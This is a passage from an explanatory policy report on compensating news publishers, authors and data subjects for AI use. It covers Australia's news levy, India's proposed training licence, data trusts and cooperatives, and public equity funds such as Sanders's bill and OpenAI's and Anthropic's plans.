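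The code applied only to platforms that carried news, which was its weakness. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 and restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 also required platforms to pay for news, and Meta responded by removing news from its services there. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* reports that Meta's Canadian news ban continues. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, saying that "people don't come to Facebook for news and political content". Google renewed many of its Australian deals.

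AI companies could avoid paying in the same way. If a law made them pay only for news they used, they could drop the publishers' sites from their training data, which barely affected general performance in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The threat to drop news would be weaker from a company whose chatbot answers questions about current events.

### A charge that platforms can bargain down

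Australia's News Bargaining Incentive, a law that took effect on 27 August 2026, applies whether or not a platform carries news. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, describes the law's charge as "a price on refusing to negotiate". The law covers social media services with more than 5 million monthly Australian users and search engines with more than 10 million, if their owner earns over A$250 million a year from advertising on them in Australia.

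KPMG's *Australia* (2026) reports that the charge is 2.75% of a platform's Australian advertising revenue from two years earlier. A platform with A$4 billion in such revenue would owe A$110 million. It can reduce the charge by paying publishers. Payments to large news groups count at 150% of their value, so about A$73 million would eliminate the charge. Payments to small and medium-sized ones count at 200%, so A$55 million would be enough.

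To receive any reduction, the platform must pay at least eight news groups, and payments to any one group can offset at most a quarter of the charge. In this example, paying a large publisher more than about A$18 million would not reduce the charge further. Four deals of that size would offset the whole charge, so the other four could be very small. The law has rules against avoidance schemes, which might catch token deals.

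If a platform pays the charge instead, the government passes the money on to news businesses. According to a second UTS (2026) commentary, ten per cent is split equally between Australian Associated Press, a news agency, and grants for very small publishers. The rest is shared among companies in proportion to the number of people they employ to report, check or edit news, including eligible freelancers but not presenters or opinion writers. Each staff member at a smaller company, a regional one or one serving diverse communities counts as 1.2. If the platform in the example made no deals and the applicants had a weighted total of 3,300 staff, companies would receive A$30,000 per weighted staff member. A regional newspaper with ten reporters, counted as 12, would receive A$360,000.

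The government estimates that platforms would pay A$350 million to A$400 million a year if they chose the charge over deals, according to ChannelNews. Publishers as a group would receive more if bargaining failed. Small publishers have the most to gain, because platforms choose which companies to make deals with, while every registered company that applies gets money under the staff formula. UTS thinks the bargaining half of the scheme mainly helps large media companies. These large companies can sign deals and still claim a share of the fund.

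The law only partly covers AI. A search engine that uses a language model to summarise its results remains liable, so AI Overviews do not exempt Google. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), a law firm, explains that services relying solely or mainly on language models fall outside the definition of search. A newspaper that loses readers to a stand-alone chatbot therefore gets nothing from the chatbot's owner under this law. The government has promised a separate response on AI. Adding chatbots to the list would not be enough, because the charge falls on advertising and many AI companies earn most of their money from subscriptions.

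American technology companies object to the whole design. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that the charge discriminates against US firms and has no meaningful connection to whether a platform benefits from news. It calls on the US government to prepare trade measures in response. The charge does lack a meaningful connection to that benefit, which is how the law prevents another withdrawal like Meta's. But a payment that a platform owes even if it uses no news is a tax to support journalism, so it has to be justified by the public value of reporting rather than as a debt for copied articles.

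### India's right to train

India's proposal would remove bargaining over AI training. A committee formed by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published it in December 2025 as "One Nation, One License, One Payment". Technology companies had wanted a free exception for text and data mining, and creators had wanted voluntary licensing. The committee rejected both, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

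It recommended a statutory licence, a legal permission to use works without asking each owner, in return for a payment set by law or by a public body. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes the result as a right to train on all lawfully accessed works. Owners could not opt out. Because the right would cover only lawfully accessed works, it would not permit downloading pirated books, and owners could presumably still refuse to hand over private archives.

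A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and pass it on. An official told reporters at a briefing covered by LexisNexis that it would ask for payment only once a company had commercialised its model. The working paper proposes charging a percentage of a system's worldwide revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

This helps small developers, whom a fixed fee can shut out. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would pay $20,000, and a company with $10 billion would pay $200 million. But a developer that gives its model away would pay nothing, however much work writers lost to the model, because the proposal has no minimum payment like GEMA's. Charging a share of worldwide revenue also becomes awkward if other countries do the same, because twenty countries charging 2% each would take 40%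 of the same revenue.

Technology companies would have to pay for material they wanted for free, and creators would lose the power to refuse. A writer who objects to AI on principle would receive a royalty but could not keep a published book out of training. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, would let owners of publicly accessible material opt out and leave private datasets to commercial licensing. It argues that a single body cannot determine the right royalty or split among creators, because finding prices is what markets do. It also calls CRCAT a monopsony. The body would be the only seller to AI companies, but it would also be creators' only source of training royalties, so they could not take their work to a better-run rival.

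None of this is law. The government was expected to amend the Copyright Act after the committee released a promised second paper, on whether copyright protects what AI systems produce. That paper was due by February 2026, but in October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had yet to prepare it.

The Delhi High Court has issued the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright, in a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the outcome a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The order is only interim, and an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warns developers against misreading it. If the final judgment holds that training is lawful without permission,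 the royalty from a statutory licence would be new income for creators. If it holds that training is unlawful without permission, the licence would take away a right that some creators could have sold for more.

### What a common rate gives up

A study for the European Parliament recommends statutory licensing as the main framework, with a regulator setting royalties that balance the interests of owners, developers and users. According to Brookings, the study argues that voluntary deals are selective, so they leave AI companies with biased and incomplete data. It also argues that creators tend to produce less when they discover that a company has used their work without paying, which eventually harms the models too. Radsch, who wrote the Brookings article, would add a right for publishers to opt out and make their own deals.

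The three sources from earlier show why that addition matters. A and B are near-duplicate news archives, C is a unique set of repair manuals, and a model trained on all three is worth 90. Suppose the company's revenue is also 90, and it must pay 30% of that into a pool whose members share the money equally.

| Arrangement | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner bargains alone | 0 | 0 | Up to 30 |
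| Statutory licence, no opt-out | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Statutory licence, C opts out | 13.5 | 13.5 | Up to 21 |

The licence keeps A and B from undercutting each other to win the company's business, because the company owes the same percentage whether it uses one archive or both. But if the manuals cost 10 a year to keep up to date, C's payment of 9 is too little, and the model loses 30 because nobody is allowed to pay C 1 more. Dividing the pool by Shapley value would still give C 9, since all three sources have the same Shapley value. Dividing it by marginal value would give C the entire 27 and the archives nothing.

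With an opt-out, C can negotiate for up to 21, which is the 30 that the manuals add to revenue minus the 9 that goes to the pool. All three sources can then survive, although developers again have to bargain with every owner who leaves. The pool also becomes less valuable as the works that are hardest to replace leave it, and AI companies will use this to argue for a lower percentage. Owners who stay still keep their statutory payment when others leave, a protection that members of a voluntary alliance lack.

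Someone also has to choose the percentage. In an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said the government set Australia's original rate of 2.25% to produce agreements worth roughly as much in total as those under the 2021 code. The rate rose to 2.5% when the government narrowed the revenue it applied to, and to 2.75% through a last-minute amendment. India's committee would have less evidence of what willing buyers pay, because a right to train would remove most of the reason for Indian deals over published work.

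Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, prefer to create that evidence through a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training. They expect market mechanisms to produce a fair split of revenue because AI can learn from so many sources. For owners like A and B, however, having so many sources makes a fair share less likely, so a learnright would mainly reward unusual collections unless owners exercised it together.

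A common rate also loses less information than it might seem, because most existing AI licences are confidential, as the Australian deals were. With a published tariff, everyone can at least see what the buyer pays. If the law made AI companies report which kinds of work they use most, a collecting body could publish that too.

### Getting the money to the right people

There is little public evidence on how accurately collecting societies pay. When GEMA, STIM and Britain's PRS for Music announced a joint licensing hub in 2015, they acknowledged that separate copyright databases had caused "delays in payment, inaccurate invoices and disputed claims". The announcement, which GEMA published, presented a single database as the remedy. It gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how large the problem was or how much the hub reduced it.

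AI training makes the task harder because it leaves no list of uses like a radio station's playlist. Takshashila fears that India's royalties may never reach creators, and points to a labour welfare fund holding 52 billion rupees that officials had collected and not paid out. The comparison is loose, but CRCAT would similarly have to bill a few companies and find millions of people to pay. Some creators could also decide not to register because the royalty they expect isn't worth the trouble of claiming.

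Australia's staff formula avoids most of this, because an official can check a newspaper's payroll without knowing which articles people read. It also funds reporting directly, by requiring companies that take the money to maintain their editorial staff for the following year, but it does not measure the quality of the reporting. Novelists and songwriters have no payroll to check, so a collecting society that pays them for AI training has to use a rough measure such as past sales, or rely on attribution software that outsiders have not yet shown to be accurate.

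## Data trusts and data cooperatives

India's proposed licence would pay writers but give them no right to refuse. Data trusts and data cooperatives put control over use ahead of payment, and some pay their members nothing. Their designers had mainly personal data in mind, such as medical records, shopping histories and people's movements, but they can also hold rights in books and recordings. Both are ways to keep a negotiator loyal to the people it represents, a loyalty that economic models of bargaining tend to assume.

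### Pooling rights under a trustee

In a trust, a trustee holds rights and must use them for the benefit of others. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, trace the arrangement to 14th-century England. A landowner leaving on crusade might transfer title to the land to someone else, then return to find that the common law offered no way to get it back. A separate court, the court of equity, began to provide a remedy. Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their rights over personal data under such a trustee.

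Those rights come from laws such as the GDPR. People in the European Union can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, have some of it moved elsewhere in a usable format, and in certain cases have it deleted. Few people use these rights. Some large organisations told researchers they had never received a request for a copy, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. A trustee could make such requests for thousands of people at once, sending their data to organisations that accept the trust's terms and withdrawing it from any that break those terms.

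Trustees owe their beneficiaries undivided loyalty, a much stricter duty than the ordinary one to take reasonable care. They can receive a fee, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with their beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee has to prove that they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to turn platforms into "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users. They argue that a company that makes money from data cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and compare it to a doctor who owns shares in a drug company and prescribes its products.

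Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts, because people disagree about risk. One trust might release health data for research, another seek the highest income, and a third disclose as little as possible. People could move between them as their views changed. But having many trusts weakens their bargaining position. If the owners of the two near-duplicate news archives join different trusts, those trusts have the same reason to undercut each other that the owners had. A trustee might even be obliged to undercut the other trust, because the duty of loyalty covers only the trustee's own beneficiaries.

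The first of two further legal problems is whether a trust can hold data. A 2019 report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that it cannot, because data is not property in the required sense. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trusts hold rights, which need not be rights to a physical thing. Trustees routinely hold bank accounts, for example, although a bank balance is only a right to payment from the bank. They also hold copyrights, so novelists who have kept the right to license their work for AI training could place that right in a trust without any new law.

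Personal data is harder for trusts to manage. Delacroix and Lawrence read the GDPR as letting people authorise a non-profit to complain on their behalf, but not to request, move or delete their data for them. Legislators would have to allow people to delegate these rights and require companies to respond faster. Companies have a month to answer a request, but an efficient system of trusts would need software to answer in milliseconds.

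### Votes, compulsory bargaining and public ownership

In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and decide how the data is used, either by vote or through an elected board. In a data trust, the beneficiaries can take a disloyal trustee to court but may have no vote. The difference can be small in practice, because a trust's terms may require the trustees to consult the beneficiaries on every major decision. ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* warns that people use the same term for different arrangements and different terms for the same one. An organisation's rules on who makes decisions and who can remove them are therefore a better guide to how it works than its name.

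Neither a trust nor a cooperative can make a company negotiate, but Prewitt's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a law that would. The essay is written as a look back from an imagined 2022 in which legislatures have created "data coalitions" that decide by member vote. A large company that wants data about a member has to negotiate with that member's coalition, so it cannot buy from whoever will sell most cheaply. In exchange for this power, members must sometimes go without a service. For example, they cannot use Slack, a workplace messaging service, if their coalition cannot agree on terms with it.

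In reality, 2022 ended without such a law, and the essay leaves a practical problem unresolved. Prewitt wants coalitions to cover even data that names nobody, such as a pharmacy's record that an unidentified person walked past on a Saturday afternoon. But finding out which coalition that person had joined would mean identifying someone the pharmacy had left anonymous. Delacroix and Lawrence see a similar danger in data trusts. iPhones regularly change the address they show to nearby networks to make their owners harder to track, and a trust might have to undo this protection to collect its members' data. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest adding random noise to the data so that no individual stands out.

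Huq (2021), in *The Public Trust in Data*, proposes a public trust that people would not have to join. American courts have long treated certain shorelines, lakes and oyster beds as assets that a state must manage for the general public. Huq wants cities and states to manage their residents' personal data in the same way, beginning with location data from phones, sensors and social media. The trust could charge companies a fee for commercial use and spend the money on residents. It could forbid some uses, such as training facial recognition on people's photographs, and require others, such as tracking a contagious disease. Courts could overrule a city that gave the data away to a few favoured firms.

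Huq recognises that officials could abuse such a store of data, so he proposes leaving it with the companies. The public would own the data, but the police could not browse it. His examples do not all follow this design. Since January 2019, New York City has required Uber and Lyft to report the time, place, route and fare of each trip and what the driver earned, so the city holds the records. In Barcelona, a bike-sharing firm must give its location data to Decidim, a city platform where residents debate how the data is used. Both examples show that a government can demand data from companies, but they do not show that it can own data that it does not hold.

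| Arrangement | Who decides on uses | What a dissatisfied person can do | What the law must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Sue the trustees or change trusts | A way to delegate personal data rights |
| Data cooperative | Members or their elected board | Vote or leave | Nothing, for data that members hand over themselves |
| Data coalition | Members, by direct or delegated vote | Vote or change coalitions | Delegation, and a duty on companies to negotiate |
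| Public trust | A city or state, under court review | Vote in elections or go to court | A statute creating the trust |

### Data about other people

Prewitt and Huq both believe that data concerns many more people than the person who supplied it. Viljoen (2021) builds a legal theory on this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. She argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about groups of people who have something in common. They can then apply what they learn to anyone in the group, including people who never gave them any data.

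Nesta, a British research foundation, describes work by Imperial College and cancer charities which found that women later diagnosed with ovarian cancer had bought more pain and indigestion remedies beforehand. Doctors could use this pattern to detect cancer earlier in women who had never shared their purchase data, but an insurer could also use it to charge those women more.

Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company collecting the data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and others who share the relevant features. Data law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, as do the usual proposals for reform, which would either let people own and sell their data or strengthen their personal rights over it. Neither reform would help a woman whose premium rises because of data on other women's shopping, since she had no part in their agreement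 with the company, even though they may have consented freely and been paid well.

In the earlier example of two people with closely correlated data, a person who refuses to sell while the other sells is in the same position, losing privacy worth 0.81 and receiving nothing. Viljoen is concerned less with privacy than with inequality. She thinks data use is wrong when it creates or worsens unequal relations between people, and that preventing this requires democratic institutions that can weigh the interests of everyone affected.

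If she is right, neither better prices nor a tax will be enough. The same shopping records can be used to save lives or to raise premiums, and a charge per record would burden the cancer researcher as much as the insurer. A single carbon tax avoids this problem because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whichever factory emits it. With data, somebody has to decide which uses to allow. A legislature could forbid insurers to use shopping data, for example, which would protect every woman at once. Delacroix and Lawrence accept the need for such rules. They see trusts as a way to make the many choices that legislation leaves open, within limits that might include a duty on all trusts to share certain health data.

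Trusts and cooperatives only partly answer Viljoen's argument, because their members are seldom the only people affected. Only the shoppers, and not the other women, could vote on a deal with the insurer. Huq's public trust gives every resident a say through elections, which is closer to what Viljoen wants. Even so, a city's residents are a tiny share of the people affected by an AI model trained on the whole web.

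### What a personal right still protects

A defender of individual rights can reply that democratic control does little to protect members who are outvoted. Suppose a cooperative of 10,000 patients votes to share its records with a drug company, and six of them have a disease so rare that people who know them would recognise their records even without names. The other 9,994 can outvote them while facing little of this risk. An individual right of refusal would let the six withhold their records whatever the result of the vote.

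Prewitt answers that decisions about data should resemble voting more than spending, because they affect other people, and that members who disagree can leave. But leaving does not help the six patients if the company already has their records. Collective arrangements also depend on individual rights, since a trustee can pool people's rights to move and delete their data only if those rights exist.

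Withholding data is a much weaker defence against inference. The woman with the higher premium has nothing to withhold, because the insurer found the pattern without her data. Personal vetoes therefore work well for records that could identify someone, but decisions about patterns need a wider group. One cooperative has combined personal consent with collective rules for about a decade.

### A Swiss health cooperative

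MIDATA is a non-profit cooperative in Zürich, founded in 2015. People open an account on its platform, store their health data there, and choose which research projects may use it. According to MIDATA's *Become a member*, account holders who live in Switzerland can join the cooperative, elect its board and auditors, and decide on its articles of association. Members also elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests, according to a New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*.

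The members vote on how the platform works, but encryption prevents them from releasing someone else's records by vote. *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* explains that only the account holder has the key, so not even the managers can read the data without permission. Three independent companies, including two teams of ethical hackers, had tested the platform's security by May 2016.

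MIDATA does not offer members an income. It compares contributing data to giving blood, argues that such cooperatives work best without financial incentives, and puts any profit back into its services. Online Info's *MIDATA Genossenschaft* listed it as active in June 2026, so it has outlasted many projects of this kind. It is less clear how many people it serves, because its main page gives no figures for members or income. The page quotes a case study by Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, which concluded that MIDATA's model "empowers the people involved the most". This conclusion is about the cooperative's rules and does not show how many members use their vote.

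Each MIDATA account holder decides alone whether to share their records. This protects members but limits the cooperative's bargaining power, because it can advise them to refuse a drug company but cannot withhold their records as a block. Although this matters little to an organisation that wants to support research, it would be a serious limitation for one that wanted to bargain with AI companies over price.

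### The drivers who sold data to cities

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hailing and delivery drivers, set out to sell data. Hays Witt and Matt Schumwinger founded it in 2019, according to the DRK Foundation, one of its funders. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* points out that companies such as Uber know where and when drivers earn most but share little of this with them. Drivers used the cooperative's free app to record their hours and earnings and learn from the results. The cooperative planned to cover its costs by selling the pooled data to local and state governments, which could use it to plan transport and write policy. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that Witt wanted to give drivers back some ownership and control.

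The cooperative did not last as an independent business. By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory described its work largely in the past tense, said it was in a phase of "reflection and introspection", and listed its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. Later that year, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) reported that the cooperative had come under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a project that helps drivers and researchers investigate the platforms. Grants from DRK, Mozilla and the Rockefeller Foundation had helped launch the cooperative but did not give it a lasting income.

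A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to make money selling data to cities. A city wants to know what share of drivers wait more than ten minutes between trips. If the cooperative can survey 1,000 drivers chosen at random, the answer will be accurate to within about three percentage points. If the city pays $100,000, that comes to $100 a driver. Surveying 10,000 drivers would narrow the margin to one point, but few cities would pay ten times as much for the extra precision, and at the same total price each driver's share would fall to $10. If the app costs $500,000 a year to run, the cooperative needs five such cities before it can pay drivers anything.

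Real volunteers are also not a random sample, which makes their data less useful to a planner. And a city has little reason to pay drivers for partial records if it can order companies to hand over complete ones. New York's rule of January 2019, the year Driver's Seat began, gave the city records of every Uber and Lyft trip.

Small pools of data can still be useful as evidence. FairFare, a tool researchers built with a Colorado union of ride-hailing drivers, collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. The union used it to estimate how much of each fare the platforms kept. The union's organisers reported that the results influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 state law requiring the platforms to disclose more. The drivers could not withhold anything that Uber needed, but they could show legislators what was happening to their pay without having to find a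 buyer for the data.

### A union for chatbot conversations

Nesta reports that the First International Data Union (FIDU) was founded in 2025, after OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to remember more of users' past conversations. A chatbot that stores details of someone's worries, plans and work for years may hold a fuller picture of that person than anyone else has. FIDU wants to keep this information under its members' control and manage it according to their values. It is too new to show whether many people will join or what an AI company would concede to those who do.

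FIDU's choice of data is promising because members keep having new conversations, and an AI company cannot learn from those they decide to have elsewhere. Members are also customers, so they could boycott a service as well as withhold data from it, but FIDU would need alternatives good enough for them to switch to.

Nesta promises much more money. It estimates that British households each pay about £1,000 a year for free websites, through the advertising costs that companies add to their prices. Nesta argues that if everyone belonged to a data union, advertisers would buy data and attention from the unions, and members would receive cash. The £1,000 is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it includes the cost of running search engines and social networks, which somebody would still have to pay, and payments to the websites that carry the advertisements.

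### Recruiting members and keeping them involved

Nesta concedes that data unions have a "cold start" problem, which it compares to Britain trying to switch to driving on the right by asking each motorist to change independently. A union with few members has little to offer a buyer and little power to refuse one, so nobody gains much by joining early. Driver's Seat and MIDATA dealt with this by offering a service that was useful from the first day. Driver's Seat provided an app that analysed members' earnings, and MIDATA provided a secure store for their health records. Such a service can attract members before the organisation has any bargaining power, but it costs money long before the pooled data is worth anything.

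Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data would join, so trusts would mainly help those who need them least. As one remedy, they consider placing everyone who makes no choice in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, and reminding them often that they can switch. Defaults are powerful, as the Anthropic book settlement showed when very few people opted out. Delacroix and Lawrence urge caution because a default trust makes decisions for people who never chose it. They propose regular reviews of whether its terms still serve its members.

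People who sign up may not take part. Nesta fears that if too few members engage, a union's leaders will drift away from what members want and lose their claim to speak for them. Research collections of blood and tissue have faced this problem for decades. According to *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, experts still lead many, if not most, of the committees that decide who may use such collections, even where patients have seats. Experts may well make good decisions, but a trust that relies on them cannot claim the democratic authority Viljoen and Prewitt want.

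### Loyalty and old data

Whoever controls a large pool of data will get offers for it. Nesta doubts that good intentions are enough, and points to Google, DeepMind and OpenAI as organisations whose early ideals came under pressure from the business of collecting data and attention. Trust law gives beneficiaries a better defence, because a court can remove a disloyal trustee. But as Delacroix and Lawrence admit, strict duties may make little difference if a trustee who causes serious harm cannot afford to compensate for it. Trustees may therefore need liability insurance, which someone must pay for. Delacroix and Lawrence raise the possibility of public funding, on the grounds that trustees would provide a public service much as doctors do.

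MIDATA has gone further than the law requires by making it technically impossible for its managers to sell members' records in secret. The same method would be hard to apply to an AI licence. A cooperative of novelists can encrypt its manuscripts, but once it lets a company train on them, the company has the text and only a contract limits how it uses it. To keep control, the cooperative would have to inspect what the company does, which is expensive for a small organisation.

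None of these organisations has found a way to recover data that companies have already used. The GDPR's right to deletion has exceptions, for instance when a company has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data or when deletion would seriously damage research. Deleting a file also does not by itself change a model trained on it. FIDU avoids this problem by concentrating on future conversations. An authors' trust founded today could do something similar with new books and unpublished archives, but it would have much less bargaining power over the older books that Meta has already trained on.

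## Co-ownership through data equity, public funds and self-priced licences

Owning part of an AI company or its model would let authors share in the value of books they can no longer withhold. Part-owners could receive a share of any profits each year. In 2026 a left-wing American senator, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed such plans, but they differed widely on who should control the shares.

### Two claims to ownership

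RadicalxChange separates two arguments for sharing ownership. Data equity gives shares to the people whose data trained a model, on the grounds that a company used their particular works without paying. Public equity gives a share to a whole population, on the grounds that society produced the knowledge inside the models and bears the risks of AI without sharing in the gains. A novelist in Nairobi may have a good claim to data equity in an American company but none to an American public fund, while a retired miner in Ohio who has never posted online may have a good claim only to the fund.

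The 2021 Anthropic memo proposed data equity, which treats a trained model as a kind of company with the contributors among its shareholders. The memo called this a sort of "guaranteed basic capital". Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, and this would later become a norm and then a legal right. Dividing the shares by contribution raises all the problems of measuring contributions. Models are also short-lived, and a share in one pays nothing once its developer retires it, even if the next model was trained on the same books. Contributors would need shares in the developer, or a rule that carries their claims over from one model to the next.

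RadicalxChange expects equity to keep contributors interested in improving the models, but this is doubtful for individuals. If 100 million people share 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, each owns $500 worth. Someone whose next article adds $1,000 to the company's value gains far less than a cent as a shareholder. The shares would reward new work only if the company issued more of them in return.

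Public equity avoids measurement, but the claim behind it is very broad. Drug companies also rely on publicly funded science, and novelists on a language they did not invent, yet few people would give the public half of a drug company or half of a novelist's earnings. Supporters can answer that AI companies copy the shared material directly and sell a product that may replace the people who wrote it. *Dismantling AI capitalism* (Verdegem, 2022) also compares AI to electricity, a technology that affects whole economies, and argues that society should have a larger role in organising it because a few companies control the data, computing power and expertise. These are good reasons for some public claim, but they do not settle how large it should be.

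### How a share differs from a fee or a benefit

Suppose an AI company offers an author either a single fee of 10 or 1% of its profits. If profits are 100 a year, the share pays 1 a year and takes ten years to match the fee. If profits grow to 1,000, the share pays 10 a year. If the company fails, the share is worthless, while an author who took the fee keeps it. A royalty on revenue would also grow with the business, but a shareholder may also have a vote and can benefit if the company is sold.

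A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone a benefit. RadicalxChange argues that such a benefit lasts only as long as it suits politicians, whereas ownership is hard to take away. This argument is strong for shares that people hold in their own names, because courts protect private property, but weaker for a public fund, because the legislature that creates the fund can later change who gets the money.

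### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The bill calls AI "a public resource" and accuses a few oligarchs of essentially stealing the work of writers, musicians, scientists and ordinary citizens. The bill uses this argument for data equity to support public equity, since the money would go to Americans in general rather than to the people whose work the companies used.

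The bill would work as follows:

1. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations.
2. A company that also runs other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury holds half of the total. A company with 100 million shares therefore issues another 100 million, which halves every existing owner's percentage.
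4. The shares go into a fund run by seven commissioners, who vote them and choose as many company directors as the shares allow.
5. Each year Congress may spend an amount equal to 5% of the fund's market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing.

A company could not easily escape by moving abroad, because the bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept a majority and it had no substantial business in its new country.

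Sanders's bill counts only gross receipts from the AI business, although Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that he chose gross receipts as the test in order to count money from all sources and catch more companies. The bill is still broad, because it includes chipmakers and owners of large data centres that may never have trained a model on anyone's writing. There is an economic case for including them, because when chips are scarce, their makers can charge AI companies so much that a good part of the value of the training data becomes profit on chips.

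Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists Sanders as the only sponsor and referral to the Finance Committee as the last action. Like the musicians' bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends.

### Finding the cash

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. Five per cent of that each year would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

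The fund would receive shares rather than cash, though, and under the bill the annual payments may not force it to sell any. If it sells none, the cash has to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, and many AI companies do not yet make a profit. The commissioners could choose to sell some shares, but they would also give up the votes attached to them.

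Sanders's office is also only partly right to say that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, so they would not lose invested money. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and the payments would shrink with it. Even the full $350 billion is small beside the losses some people expect AI to cause. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the fund could replace about 3% of their pay.

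Alaska's Permanent Fund is the best-known American precedent. The state set it up 50 years ago with oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend for decades. The findings in Sanders's bill list recent dividends: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A summary of the bill, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts the Alaska fund's assets at more than $89 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of roughly 740,000 residents takes less than 1% of that. A 5% payout, the rate in the bill, would come to about $6,000 each.

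Alaska's fund has therefore lasted, but the size of its dividend has been much less stable. State politicians decide each year how much to pay residents and how much to spend on public services, and Sanders's bill would give Congress the same choice. Spending the money on services is not necessarily worse. A Texas fund, for example, distributed nearly $5 billion to the state's schools for the 2026–27 school year. But a family could not plan around an AI dividend that might fall by more than two-thirds in three years, as Alaska's did.

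### OpenAI's fund and other small stakes

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, quotes the plan at length. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund, including people who own no shares today. It would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in the much larger group of businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. This spread would protect the fund if competition reduced AI companies' profits and their customers gained instead.

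OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", leaves politicians and AI companies to decide together how to "seed" the fund. How much the public gains depends almost entirely on that decision. If the government buys shares at the market price, the public pays 100 for something worth 100, and AI companies give up nothing. If the companies donate the shares or owe them as a tax, the public gains the full 100. The paper also does not say how large the fund should be.

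Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more specific elsewhere. Gardels reports his idea of taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a fund kept all of these shares, and the new shares made up 2.5% of the total each time, it would own

1 − 0.975ⁿ

of each company after n years. That is 22% after ten years and just over half after 28. Yet when Altman met Sanders in June 2026, he said he supported public equity but not a 50% stake, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. The two plans differ less in where they end up than in how fast they get there, and a slow tax gives investors decades of notice.

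By July, OpenAI was discussing a much smaller contribution, a single 5% stake for the US government. TechSpot reports that Altman and other executives had suggested that each leading American AI company give a 5% stake to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so a 5% stake in it would have been worth about $43 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the payment would be about $100 a year.

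The government took such a stake in August 2025, when it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, as Tom's Hardware notes. President Trump has spoken favourably of a public stake in AI, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) noted in June that no sovereign wealth fund yet existed, although he had ordered a plan for one in February 2025.

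In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its stock, subject to shareholders' approval, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund inside the company, though no law required it to. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will be a limited-liability company. Unlike a charitable foundation, it will not have to give away at least 5% of its assets each year. It will also have to disclose less than a foundation and can pay individuals more freely. Anthropic has promised details of how it will govern the fund, but for now the public has no vote in it and no enforceable claim on the money.

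| Plan | Size of stake | Who controls it | Who benefits |
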